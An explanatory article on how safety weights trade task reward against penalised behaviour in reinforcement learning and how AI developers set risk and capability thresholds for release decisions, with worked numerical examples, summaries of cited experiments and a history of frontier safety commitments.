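# Safety weights in AI training and risk thresholds in AI release decisions

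## What are a safety weight and a risk threshold, and where does each act?

A safety weight is a number used in training an AI system. It sets how much success at a task to give up to avoid one unit of behaviour that the designers consider unsafe. A risk threshold is a limit in a developer's rules for deciding whether to release a system. Beyond that limit, the developer considers the danger too great and must add protections or stop. Both trade safety against performance, but they apply at different stages, and different people usually control them.

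### Reward, safety cost and the weight between them

The weight belongs to reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step the system observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that scores the immediate result. The rule that turns situations into actions is the policy, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. Nobody supplies the correct action. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the total task reward the system collects, averaged over many runs. (Textbooks usually count later rewards at a discount, which changes nothing below.)

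The total matters because a good decision can look bad at first. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that provides wireless coverage to a crowd. Hovering over the crowd earns the most immediate reward, but a drone that never leaves to recharge soon loses power and fails the mission.

If the reward covers only the task, training has nothing to steer the system away from harm on the way to it. Designers can therefore keep a separate score. Each time the system does something they have marked as unsafe, it collects a penalty, and the safety cost is the total of those penalties, averaged over many runs. In Bista's drone network the penalties fall due when, for example, a battery drops below 15% or two drones come closer than a minimum distance. Training then needs some way to combine the two scores, and the simplest is to subtract one from the other:

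training objective = return − λ × safety cost

The Greek letter λ (lambda) stands for the safety weight. At zero, training ignores safety cost altogether.

Take a delivery robot on a city pavement. It earns one point for each parcel it delivers, and it collects one unit of safety cost each time it passes within half a metre of a pedestrian. Suppose it could learn any of three ways of driving, with these daily averages:

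| Driving | Parcels (return) | Close passes (safety cost) | Objective at λ = 0.5 | Objective at λ = 0.8 | Objective at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 | 6 | **17.0** | 15.2 | 11.0 |
| Medium | 18 | 3 | 16.5 | **15.6** | 13.5 |
| Slow | 16 | 1 | 15.5 | 15.2 | **14.5** |

Training favours whichever policy scores highest, so the robot ends up fast at a weight of 0.5, medium at 0.8 and slow at 1.5. At 0.8, the designer accepts one more close pass whenever it brings in more than 0.8 of a parcel. Any value of λ sets an exchange rate like this, though few designers would think of it that way. The objective for a real system usually has several weights. In Bista's drone example, energy use, collisions and broken rules each have their own. Bista warns that too heavy a weight on energy yields drones that save their batteries but serve people badly, while penalties that are too weak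 may let the drones break their safety constraints.

The designer can instead set a cost limit, d, which is the highest average safety cost that training allows. With d set at 3, the robot must deliver as many parcels as possible while averaging no more than three close passes a day, and the designer doesn't have to decide how many parcels a close pass is worth. Fast driving breaks the limit, and slow driving delivers two fewer parcels than medium driving, which also meets the limit, so medium driving is the best choice.

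Both versions depend on the list of penalties. Safety cost measures only what the designers thought to penalise, in the situations that training included. For example, a robot that has learned to keep half a metre from pedestrians may still block a wheelchair ramp if training never penalised that.

### Risk and the limits people put on it

At release, the developer needs a broader notion because the harm has not happened and may never happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act uses the same two components. Neither definition specifies how to combine them. A certain loss of one life and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a thousand lives have the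 same expected number of deaths, but a regulator might reasonably forbid one and permit the other.

Risk tolerance is the level of risk a decision-maker will accept. Ideally it is a probability of a stated harm per year, but in AI it seldom is. Bengio and colleagues observe that companies often set it implicitly, through their policies and practices. Some companies express it as marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models already pose.

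To apply a risk tolerance, someone has to turn it into a threshold that a model either crosses or does not. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to do this. A developer can limit the risk directly, for instance by capping how many percentage points a system may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Or it can set a capability threshold, a specified ability that calls for stronger protections or a halt once a model has it. One example, from Anthropic's policy as it stood in 2025, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

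Koessler and colleagues regard a direct limit on risk as more principled than a limit on capabilities. But it is easier to test for a capability than to estimate a probability, and most companies have built their rules on capabilities. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) call capability an imperfect proxy for risk in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. Two equally capable models can pose very different risks if one company screens its users and the other lets anyone download the model.

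Safeguards cause that difference. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance that a model's abilities cause harm, such as filtering questions and answers, monitoring users, or protecting the model from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer accounts for its safeguards, and a release decision should be based on it.

### One model from training to release

A company building a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first trains it on a huge body of text, which gives the model most of its knowledge. This stage needs no safety weight because the model is learning to predict text and not yet to pursue a task.

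Then comes a stage of refinement, often with reinforcement learning, in which the company rewards the model for useful answers and penalises harmful ones. If it scores usefulness and harm separately, something has to combine the scores, and this is where a safety weight acts. The people who choose it are the engineers who design the training run. (The word has an unlucky double. A model's own "weights" are the learned numbers that make it up, and when companies speak of securing the weights they mean keeping those numbers from thieves.)

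Next the company tests what the model can do. It might give the model to people without specialist training and compare their progress on a dangerous task with that of a group who have only the internet. It compares the results with capability thresholds it wrote down in advance. If the model has reached a threshold, or the company cannot rule that out, the company adds the safeguards its policy requires. Testers then try to bypass them. According to Bengio and colleagues, company frameworks commonly require developers to evaluate capabilities first, then apply safeguards, and then either analyze the residual risk or make a structured argument that the system is safe enough.

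Last, the company's leadership decides whether the residual risk is within the company's own tolerance. It can release the model, restrict it to certain users, send it back for more safeguards or withhold it. Laws such as California's Senate Bill 53 require large developers to publish how they define their thresholds, but as of February 2026 Bengio and colleagues knew of no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk.

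In practice, companies also test models partway through training, and crossing a threshold can stop the work long before anyone proposes a release. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine contain conditions for halting deployment, and eight contain conditions for halting development.

A heavier safety weight may also lower the residual risk, because training that penalises harmful answers is itself a safeguard. But it does not necessarily bring the model back below a capability threshold. A model can learn to refuse questions about pathogens without losing any of its knowledge of them, and several of the policies that METR compared call for tests that draw out a model's full abilities.

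The two settings also differ in scale. The safety cost is an average over training runs, whereas a release decision must account for everything the model will do once it is in use. One unsafe answer in a million conversations looks negligible as an average, but at a hundred million conversations a day it means a hundred unsafe answers daily. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those answers make possible.

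### A price or a limit

A safety weight sets how much performance to give up in training for a given reduction in harm, and the amount of harm that remains is known only afterward. A risk threshold limits the harm itself, without fixing in advance how much performance must be given up to meet that limit. Emissions policy offers a similar choice between a tax, which sets a price per tonne, and a cap, which limits the total tonnes emitted.

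Suppose the delivery company doubles the reward for each parcel to two points but leaves the safety weight at 0.8, where the robot had been driving at medium speed with three close passes a day. Fast driving now scores 40 − 4.8 = 35.2, against 33.6 for medium and 31.2 for slow. The robot learns to drive fast, and close passes double from three to six a day, even though the safety weight hasn't changed. If the designer had instead set a limit of three close passes a day, the robot would have kept driving at medium speed, and the return it gave up by not driving fast would have risen from two points a day to four.

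Enforcing a threshold at release has other drawbacks. A filter that blocks weapons questions also blocks some legitimate questions from biologists, and a company that halts a release loses months of sales while its competitors continue. The company cannot know how large these losses will be when it sets the threshold, perhaps years before a model reaches it. How firmly the threshold holds therefore depends on the company's willingness to accept them when they come.

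Both weights and limits can act in training and in release decisions. In training, a cost limit sets the amount of cost allowed. Methods that enforce one often use an adaptive multiplier, a safety weight that training raises when cost exceeds the limit and lowers when cost is below it. Bista calls this multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation". A company that judges each release by setting its benefits against its risks is also using a weight, even if its policy document refers to thresholds. A capability threshold fixes a level of ability, which fixes a level of harm only to the extent that ability and harm are correlated.

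### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of limiting a cost in training comes from the theory of constrained Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, in which what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The constrained version adds costs and caps them. The usual reference is Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which deals with a single controller that has several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within bounds. The framework is not specific to safety, but reinforcement learning researchers adopted it and used the bounded cost to represent unsafe behaviour. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still credits its definition to Altman.

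Risk thresholds for release decisions come from risk management in other industries. Risk management standards typically divide the work into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. Evaluating a risk means comparing its level with criteria for what is acceptable, and a threshold is one such criterion. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo from the University of Oxford, looks for gaps and conflicts between AI companies' frameworks and the international standards. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the frameworks and standards do not yet fully align.

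AI companies began publishing policies of this kind in September 2023. The next month, in a paper on safety processes for the most capable models, the UK government advised developers to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular measures at each, and be ready to pause if those measures were not in place.

At the AI Seoul Summit, hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea on 21 May 2024, 16 companies publicly promised to follow much of that advice. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, they agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the companies, which include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.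 They were to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. In the extreme case, if they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The promise was voluntary and set no numerical threshold. According to the text quoted by Raman and colleagues, a company may define its thresholds using model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which the model will be used, or other relevant factors, as long as it is possible to assess whether a model has breached them. At the end of the summit, 27 nations also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, the UK government announced. Companies published their own documents sooner, and METR counted twelve companies that had done so by December 2025.

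## What happens to a system's behaviour when the safety weight is changed?

The delivery robot drove more slowly as its safety weight rose from 0.5 to 1.5, and it passed close to fewer pedestrians. Any other set of policies would show the same pattern, provided that training always finds the highest-scoring policy. Most experiments on simulated robots also show this pattern, but in some of them a higher weight did not improve safety, or made one measure of safety worse.

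### Why a heavier weight cannot raise cost in theory

Write R for return and C for safety cost, so that training at weight λ seeks the policy with the largest R − λC. Suppose that the best policy at a low weight λ₁ has return R₁ and cost C₁, and that the best policy at a higher weight λ₂ has return R₂ and cost C₂. At its own weight, each policy scores at least as well as the other:

R₁ − λ₁C₁ ≥ R₂ − λ₁C₂

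R₂ − λ₂C₂ ≥ R₁ − λ₂C₁

Adding the two lines and cancelling the returns gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₁ − C₂) ≥ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C₂ cannot be larger than C₁.

Rearranging the first inequality gives R₁ − R₂ ≥ λ₁(C₁ − C₂), so return cannot rise with the weight either. If the two costs are equal, the returns must be equal too, so a heavier weight should never reduce return without also reducing cost. When cost does fall, the return lost per unit of cost avoided is between λ₁ and λ₂.

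None of this depends on what the system is or how it works. But the proof gives only the direction of the change, not how far cost will fall or at which weight.

### Switches, plateaus and gaps

Suppose a system could learn any of four policies:

| Policy | Return | Safety cost | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 2.4 | Score at λ = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5 | **7.5** | 5.0 | −2.0 | −3.0 |
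| B | 8 | 2 | 7.0 | **6.0** | **3.2** | 2.8 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | **3.0** |
| D | 5 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

A and B tie at λ = 2/3, where 10 − 5λ = 8 − 2λ. B and C tie at λ = 2.5, where 8 − 2λ = 3. So A scores highest when λ is below 2/3, B when it is between 2/3 and 2.5, and C when it is above 2.5.

More than tripling the safety weight, from 0.7 to 2.4, does not change the system's behaviour, but raising it from 2.4 to 2.6 cuts return from 8 to 3 and cost from 2 to 0. An engineer who tries only the first increase may well conclude that the weight hardly matters.

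D is never the best policy at any weight, because it beats B only at weights above 3 and C only at weights below 2. D is still a sensible compromise, safer than B and more productive than C, and some designers would prefer it to either. On a graph with cost along the bottom and return up the side, the straight line from C to B passes through a return of 5.5 at a cost of 1, and D sits just below it at 5. Maximising R − λC can select only policies on the upper edge of such a graph. If D had a return of 6, it would be above the line and would be the best policy at weights between 2 and 3. With its return of 5, a designer who wants D must specify it in another way, for instance with a cost limit of 1.

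A real system can learn a vast number of policies, so the steps may be too small to notice. The effect of changing the weight then depends on the shape of the upper edge. Where the edge curves strongly, cost falls gradually as the weight rises. Where it is nearly straight, very different policies score almost the same at one particular weight, and a small change around that weight can move the system from one end of the straight section to the other.

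### A weight means nothing without its units

If the designers of the four-policy system start recording each unit of cost as ten, they must divide λ by ten to get the same results, even though the behaviour and the harm have not changed. The switch from B to C now happens at λ = 0.25. If they leave λ at 1, training that used to produce B will produce C. If they instead multiply every reward by ten, they must also multiply λ by ten.

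A weight of 1 in one laboratory can therefore be far stricter than a weight of 5 in another. Comparing them requires knowing how each laboratory scored its rewards and penalties, and whether its software rescaled them before training. Such rescaling is common. In *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues cut off the most extreme 1% of rewards, shrink the rest so that none exceeds 0.9, and apply their weights to the adjusted rewards.

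Some methods try to remove the effect of units. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains models that control robots from camera images and instructions, warns that subtracting λ times cost from reward leaves the trade-off sensitive to a hand-picked λ. Its own method compares a group of attempts at the same task and normalises their rewards and costs separately before combining them. If normalising means dividing by the spread within the group, as it usually does, then multiplying every cost by ten makes no difference. But the weight then applies to differences in cost relative to the spread among the current attempts. As the robot improves and its attempts become more alike, the same weight gives the same penalty for smaller and smaller differences in cost.

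Dividing costs by their standard deviation does not put different tasks on a common scale either. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) did this for five simulated tasks in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*. The largest tested weight up to which the system kept more than three quarters of its return was 1 in a maze and 30 in two of the other tasks.

Engineers often find a weight by trying several. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) trained agents in small grid worlds with different penalties for disturbing their surroundings, for example by making some situations impossible to return to. It tuned the weight separately for each combination of penalty and grid world, keeping the value that gave the best average performance over the last 100 runs.

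### What sweeps of fixed weights have found

To see how behaviour responds, researchers run a sweep, in which they train the same system several times with a different fixed weight each time. Chemingui and colleagues did this on DroneCircle, a simulation that rewards a drone for flying fast around a circle and penalises it for leaving a safe zone. The drone learned only from recorded flights, with no trial and error of its own. In one set of runs the cost limit was 5:

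| Probable weight | Reward (0 = lowest known, 1 = highest) | Cost as a multiple of the limit | Cost in original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 18.18 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 16.52 | 83 |
| 1.12 | 0.55 | 2.47 | 12 |
| 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0 |

These are probably the weights used, but the published results number the settings ("Arm 0" to "Arm 4") without giving their values. Each arm uses one fixed weight. The grid of weights always starts at zero and has a default maximum of 5. The values here come from an example that Chemingui and colleagues give elsewhere in the paper.

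The first increase in the safety weight from zero barely changes the results. The second removes most of the cost and more than a third of the reward, and at that weight and above, the drone stays inside the safe zone. An adaptive multiplier reached a reward of 0.49 with a cost of 0.23 times the limit, close to the result of the fourth fixed weight.

Further runs with cost limits of 20 and 40 fill in more of the curve. At a weight of zero, the drone's cost was about 91 in its original units under all three limits, as expected, because the limit plays no part in training then. The ratio of cost to limit fell from 18.18 to 4.54 and 2.27 only because the limits were higher.

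The method shrinks the intermediate weights when the limit is looser, by about 34% for a limit of 20 and 46% for a limit of 40. If the example grid is the right one, cost falls with each increase in weight, from about 83 units at a weight of 0.5 to 75 at 0.60, 56 at 0.74, 12 at 1.12 and 3 at 1.34. Roughly three quarters of the whole reduction comes between weights of 0.5 and 1.12.

A nearly straight upper edge would produce a drop like that, and the edge does look straight here. Between 12 and 91 units of cost, reward rises by about 0.045 for every ten extra units, and all the runs fall close to that line. However, the results come from one simulated drone and have no error bars.

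Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) found something similar in a much larger sweep, reported in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot on four navigation tasks with a wide range of fixed weights, trying 25 values between 0 and 2 on the simplest task. Each run lasted ten million steps, and they averaged the results over ten repetitions. They plotted return and cost against the weight and marked the weight at which cost fell to a limit of 25. That weight differed from task to task, and return kept dropping as the weight rose past it. They concluded that the curves offered no general intuition for choosing a weight. Return and cost were also almost linearly related, but they could not tell whether this came from the way these particular tasks score reward and cost.

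The original experiments did not correct for the size of the rewards, so some of the difference between tasks may have come from the units used. In a March 2026 revision, Spoor and colleagues rescaled the training updates to give λ a consistent meaning, and tested 25 weights from 0.1 to 10 on eight tasks. As the weight rose, cost fell in all eight tasks, and return also fell, apart from small increases in two. These results support the theory well, at least for averages over many runs of simple simulated robots.

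Kwon and colleagues tested eight weights from 0.3 to 1000 and got a less tidy result. They applied the weight after training. Their system has a component that predicts the immediate cost of each possible action, and the weight makes actions with a high predicted cost less likely. This is mathematically similar to the training objective. The adjusted system minimises λ times predicted cost plus a measure of how far it has moved from its original behaviour, so staying close to that behaviour takes the place of return. Kwon and colleagues prove that, in any given situation, a higher λ never raises the average predicted cost of the next action.

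They wanted a fixed weight for each task to compare with their adaptive method. Their rule was to take the weight with the fewest runs over budget, as long as return was not clearly below its level at zero. In CarGoal, where a simulated car must find a goal among hazards that it cannot sense until it touches them, no tested weight met the rule. Even 0.3, the smallest, cost too much return, and they used it only because it came closest. On new tasks, the chosen weights had these effects:

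| Task | Weight | Return | Average cost | Runs over budget | Average overspend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (maze) | 0.3 | 0.877 → 0.831 | 3.64 → 3.47 | 20.9% → 19.0% | 0.54 → 0.46 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 1 | 0.156 → 0.150 | 10.20 → 10.17 | 13.9% → 13.7% | 4.24 → 4.43 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 0.3 | 0.506 → 0.484 | 14.28 → 13.29 | 20.1% → 18.7% | 5.72 → 5.06 |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 0.3 | 220.9 → 220.8 | 3.89 → 3.94 | 18.2% → 18.0% | 2.20 → 2.25 |
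| Ant (running) | 10 | 289.0 → 274.4 | 3.54 → 3.49 | 21.0% → 17.4% | 1.56 → 1.78 |

The first figure in each pair is for a weight of zero. Overspend is the amount by which a run exceeds its budget, counted as zero for runs that stay within it. Most of the changes are small, and those in PointGoal and HalfCheetah could easily be noise. With a weight of 10, Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, broke its budget less often, but its average overspend rose because the runs that went over did so by more. Whether this is safer depends on whether one large violation is worse than several small ones.

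### Why real training can break the rule

The proof holds only if training finds the best policy at every weight. But neural networks learn through many small adjustments, and a large safety weight can disrupt this process.

Suppose a robot controls a single number, its speed x, where a negative value means reverse. Its return is 4x and its safety cost is x², so at weight λ the best speed is 2/λ. At each step, training moves x by 0.1 times the slope of the objective, 4 − 2λx. Starting from x = 1 with a weight of 4, the speed goes to 0.6, then 0.52, then 0.504, and settles at the best value, 0.5. With a weight of 11, the best speed is about 0.18, but x jumps from 1 to −0.8 and then to 1.36. Each overshoot is a fifth larger than the one before, so the robot with the heavier weight ends up much more dangerous. In this case, dividing each step by 1 + λ fixes the problem, and the speed falls steadily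 to about 0.18.

Peng, Duan and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian*, describe the same problem in a simulation of one car following another, and their remedy also includes dividing by 1 + λ. Their penalty differs slightly from a plain safety weight because it grows with the square of the shortfall from a required probability of staying safe. A small multiplier on the penalty left the policy seriously short of that probability, while a large one caused rapid oscillation and frequent violations. They compare the penalty to a thermostat-like controller that reacts only to the present error, which never reaches its target if the reaction is too weak and keeps overshooting if it is too strong.

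Learning by trial and error can also cause problems, because an agent's early attempts are clumsy and may incur heavy penalties. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) notes that too large a penalty can make an agent too conservative to explore. In the four-policy example, an agent that incurs heavy penalties before it finds B may settle on C, even at a weight where B would score twice as much.

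Spoor and colleagues saw signs of this. On their two hardest tasks, an adaptive multiplier finished with a higher return than the best fixed weight under the same cost limit. That shouldn't have been possible if the fixed-weight runs had found the best policy for their weight. The fixed-weight runs had also learned more cautiously from the start, whereas the adaptive runs prioritised reward at first and reduced cost later.

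DroneCircle has a similar anomaly. Raising the probable weight from 2.5 to 5 lowered reward from 0.47 to 0.39, although cost was already zero. Reward also fell at the other two cost limits, from 0.49 to 0.40 and from 0.52 to 0.42, with almost no cost left to remove. Under exact optimisation, reward cannot fall unless cost falls too. A likely explanation is that the learner's cost estimates are imperfect and a heavier weight magnifies their errors, so the drone stays well away from places that are safe.

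Chance also affects how a system behaves. Training starts from random numbers and involves random choices throughout, which researchers fix with a starting value called the seed. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds can produce quite different systems. Chemingui and colleagues report that their adaptive method had an average cost of 0.68 times the limit on another drone task, with a standard deviation of 1.18 over three seeds. Although that average is below the limit, cost cannot be negative, so these figures are possible only if one run had a cost of about twice the limit and the other two had costs of almost zero.

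With variation like that, a sweep that trains one system per weight can easily show cost rising where its true average falls. Even with ten seeds, fixed weights in the revised study by Spoor and colleagues still missed the cost they were meant to produce. Results also depend on the learning algorithm. In a preliminary test with five seeds, Spoor and colleagues swept the weight on one navigation task using a different algorithm and got less return for a given cost than with their usual one.

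Better optimisation and more seeds would reduce these problems, but they wouldn't fix a cost signal that doesn't match the harm, as with the blocked wheelchair ramp. If policy B avoids pedestrians by driving in the cycle lane, which carries no penalty, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1 still cuts measured cost from 5 to 2, as the proof requires, but more people may get hurt.

The proof by Kwon and colleagues covers only the predicted cost of the next action. In their sweep, the share of runs over budget did not fall steadily as the weight rose in PointGoal or CarGoal, and in CarGoal it sometimes increased. They point out that different actions lead to different situations later, and that their model predicts only one step ahead. For example, a car that swerves around one hazard may then spend longer among the others.

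A penalty can also fail by being the same for everything the agent might do. One penalty in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* depended on whether the agent could still return to its starting state. In one grid world it never could, whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum of 1 and the agent behaved much like one with no penalty. When every policy gets the same penalty, raising the weight λ lowers every score by the same amount and doesn't change which policy scores highest.

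## Can a weight enforce a limit on harm?

A designer who wants the four-policy system to average at most one unit of safety cost per run can ask for exactly that:

maximise return, subject to safety cost ≤ d, where d = 1

Two of the four policies meet this limit, C (return 3, cost 0) and D (return 5, cost 1). The system can achieve a higher average return than D by mixing policies. If it tosses a coin before each run and follows B (return 8, cost 2) on heads and C on tails, its return averages 5.5 and its cost averages 1. No other mixture within the limit has a higher average return.

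### The price of a limit

If the designer relaxes the limit from 1 to 1.2, the system can follow B on 60% of runs, and its return rises to 6. For any limit between 0 and 2, each extra unit of permitted harm adds 2.5 to the best achievable return. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit. Between 2 and 5, loosening the limit lets the system replace B with A, which adds only 2/3 per unit. Above 5, the shadow price is zero because A already complies.

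The shadow price at d = 1 is also the safety weight at which B and C tie. When λ is 2.5, the deduction for each unit of cost equals the gain from that unit, so shifting runs from C to B leaves the score unchanged. Because of this tie, a designer who knows the shadow price can't count on getting the best policy that respects the limit by setting λ to 2.5 and training in the ordinary way.

### Why the right weight does not give the right policy

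At a weight of 2.5, B scores 8 − 5 = 3, C scores 3, and the coin toss scores 5.5 − 2.5 = 3. Every other mixture of B and C also scores 3. Training may settle on any of them, including B alone, which causes twice the permitted harm. A slightly lower weight always gives B, and a slightly higher one always gives C.

Szepesvári's *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the conclusion that the right weight can enforce a limit. Scalarization means merging several scores into one number. Szepesvári draws a comparison with rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even on average against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, so knowing how the opponent plays doesn't tell you how to play. You should still play at random, because the opponent could exploit any other strategy.

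Szepesvári grants that randomness is hard to defend in settings such as autonomous driving, where people want decisions they can explain and reproduce. In theory, little randomness is needed, because a problem with one cost limit always has a best policy that randomises in at most one situation. But banning randomness altogether makes the problem harder. Even checking whether any policy without randomness meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large problem. In the four-policy example, the ban would make D the best choice, but no weight selects D.

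*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a counterexample in which a robot patrols a base and two sites. From the base, the robot must move to site 1 or site 2. From either site, it can stay or return to base. It must spend at least a third of its time at each site and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability solves the problem, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

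If weights replace the two requirements, the robot earns 1 for each step at the base, λ₁ for each step at site 1 and λ₂ for each step at site 2. If both weights are below 1, the robot spends half its time at the base, which leaves too little for the two sites. If either exceeds 1, it moves to the site with the larger weight and stays there. If both equal 1, every step earns the same, so the solution ties with every other possible policy, including those that never visit site 2.

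### When one number is enough

Weights can still help find the best return the limit allows, through duality theory, the mathematics that links constrained problems to weighted ones. For any weight, take the best score at that weight and add the weight times the limit (λ × d). The result is never lower than the best return the limit allows. With d = 1, it is 6 + 1 = 7 at a weight of 1, 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 at 2.5, and 3 + 3 = 6 at 3. The lowest value, 5.5, equals the coin toss's return. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite a 2019 theorem that, in constrained reinforcement learning, the lowest value always equals the best return the limit allows, provided that some policy keeps harm strictly below the limit. A search over weights can therefore find the best return and the shadow price. It also finds the best policy if only one policy is best at that weight.

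A weight can produce the same policy as a limit in two kinds of case. In the first, the limit equals the cost of a policy that training would choose under some weight. With d = 2, any weight between 2/3 and 2.5 gives B, just as the delivery robot drove at medium speed under either a weight of 0.8 or a limit of 3. In the second, the trade-off is curved, so each weight has its own best policy. The robot whose return was 4x and whose cost was x² at speed x reaches a limit of 0.25 without exceeding it when λ is 4.

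Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect ties to be widespread. Because a neural network can learn so many slightly different policies, near-ties may matter more in practice than exact ties, but they cause much the same trouble. In the DroneCircle simulation, where the trade-off was almost a straight line, a modest change in the weight removed most of the cost, so a small error in the weight would leave the cost far from the limit.

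Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask more generally which goals a single reward can express. They prove that one reward, summed over steps, is enough exactly when the designer's preferences satisfy five conditions. The designer must be able to compare any two prospects, and the comparisons must not form cycles. A third condition governs how adding a step at the start affects the comparison between two futures. A limit on harm can violate the other two, independence and continuity.

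Independence means that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. With d = 1, the designer prefers C to B, because B breaks the limit. Mixing C equally with itself just gives C, which returns 3. A coin toss between B and C meets the limit and returns 5.5, so the designer prefers it to C, which violates independence.

The designer ranks the coin toss first, C second and B last, so continuity requires some blend of the coin toss and B to be exactly as good as C. But any blend that includes B has a cost above 1 and is worse than C, while the coin toss alone is better than C.

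Someone who regards these conditions as requirements of rationality could conclude that a limit on average harm is strange, because whether B is acceptable then depends on what the system does in other runs. Yet regulators impose limits like this. For instance, they cap the average emissions of the cars a manufacturer sells, which allows it to sell a heavy polluter if it also sells enough clean cars. A designer who wants this kind of limit cannot express it as a fixed weight.

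### A weight that adjusts itself

Even where a suitable weight exists, it depends on how the environment responds to the system's actions, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance. An adaptive multiplier searches for it during training, by repeating three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its average cost.
2. Add k × (cost − d) to λ, where k is a small step size, and reset λ to zero if it has become negative.
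3. Train the policy further with the new λ.

In the four-policy example, suppose k is 0.1 and λ starts at 2.45. Training produces B, whose cost is one unit over the limit, so λ rises to 2.55. Training then produces C, whose cost is one unit under the limit, so λ falls back to 2.45. This cycle repeats forever. Averaged over the rounds, return is 5.5 and cost is 1, as the designer wanted, but no single round produces a policy with that return and cost. If the engineers stop after a round that produced B, they ship a system with twice the permitted cost.

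Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, a system that keeps adjusting its multiplier meets its limits on average in the long run. They also prove that its return falls short of the best by at most an amount proportional to the step size. They train one policy that takes the multiplier as an input, and they keep updating the multiplier after deployment. In the patrol problem, the robot switches between leaving site 1 at once and staying there, and its time at the site averages one third. In a larger simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met every requirement. The released system must include a running controller that can measure the quantities being limited during use.

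Others want training to end with a policy that is good by itself. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, object that guarantees about averages hide violations during training. One of their two methods adds a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective, and also a term that discourages large multipliers. The bonus breaks ties, so if it applies to the choice between B and C, the share of runs that follow B changes smoothly with the weight, for example from 88% at λ = 2.4 to 50% at 2.5 and 12% at 2.6. Ding and colleagues prove that the final policy approaches the best constrained one, and that tightening the limit slightly during training can leave the final policy with no violation.

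### Overshoot and how to damp it

The multiplier can also swing because it reacts late. Suppose the limit is 5 and the weight that would hold cost steady is 2. In each round, cost falls by however much the weight exceeds 2, or rises by however much it falls short. Training starts with a weight of 2 and a cost of 7, and k is 1. The two columns on the right come from a modified rule that adds the latest excess cost to the weight a second time, for that round only.

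| Round | Weight, basic rule | Cost, basic rule | Weight, modified rule | Cost, modified rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 5 |

Under the basic rule, cost reaches the limit in the first round, but by then the weight is twice what it should be, so cost keeps falling. By the time the weight has come down, cost is well below the limit. The weight then drops to zero, and cost climbs back to 7. After six rounds, both cost and the weight are back where they started.

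Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain this in the language of control engineering. The basic multiplier is a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and integral control alone is prone to such cycles. They add the two other components of a standard industrial controller, known as PID for proportional, integral and derivative:

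λ = K_P × (cost − d) + K_I × (running total) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

The proportional term depends on the current excess and disappears when the excess does, as in the modified rule above. The derivative term adds weight whenever cost is rising, even if cost is still below the limit, and has no effect when cost is falling. Any negative result is set to zero.

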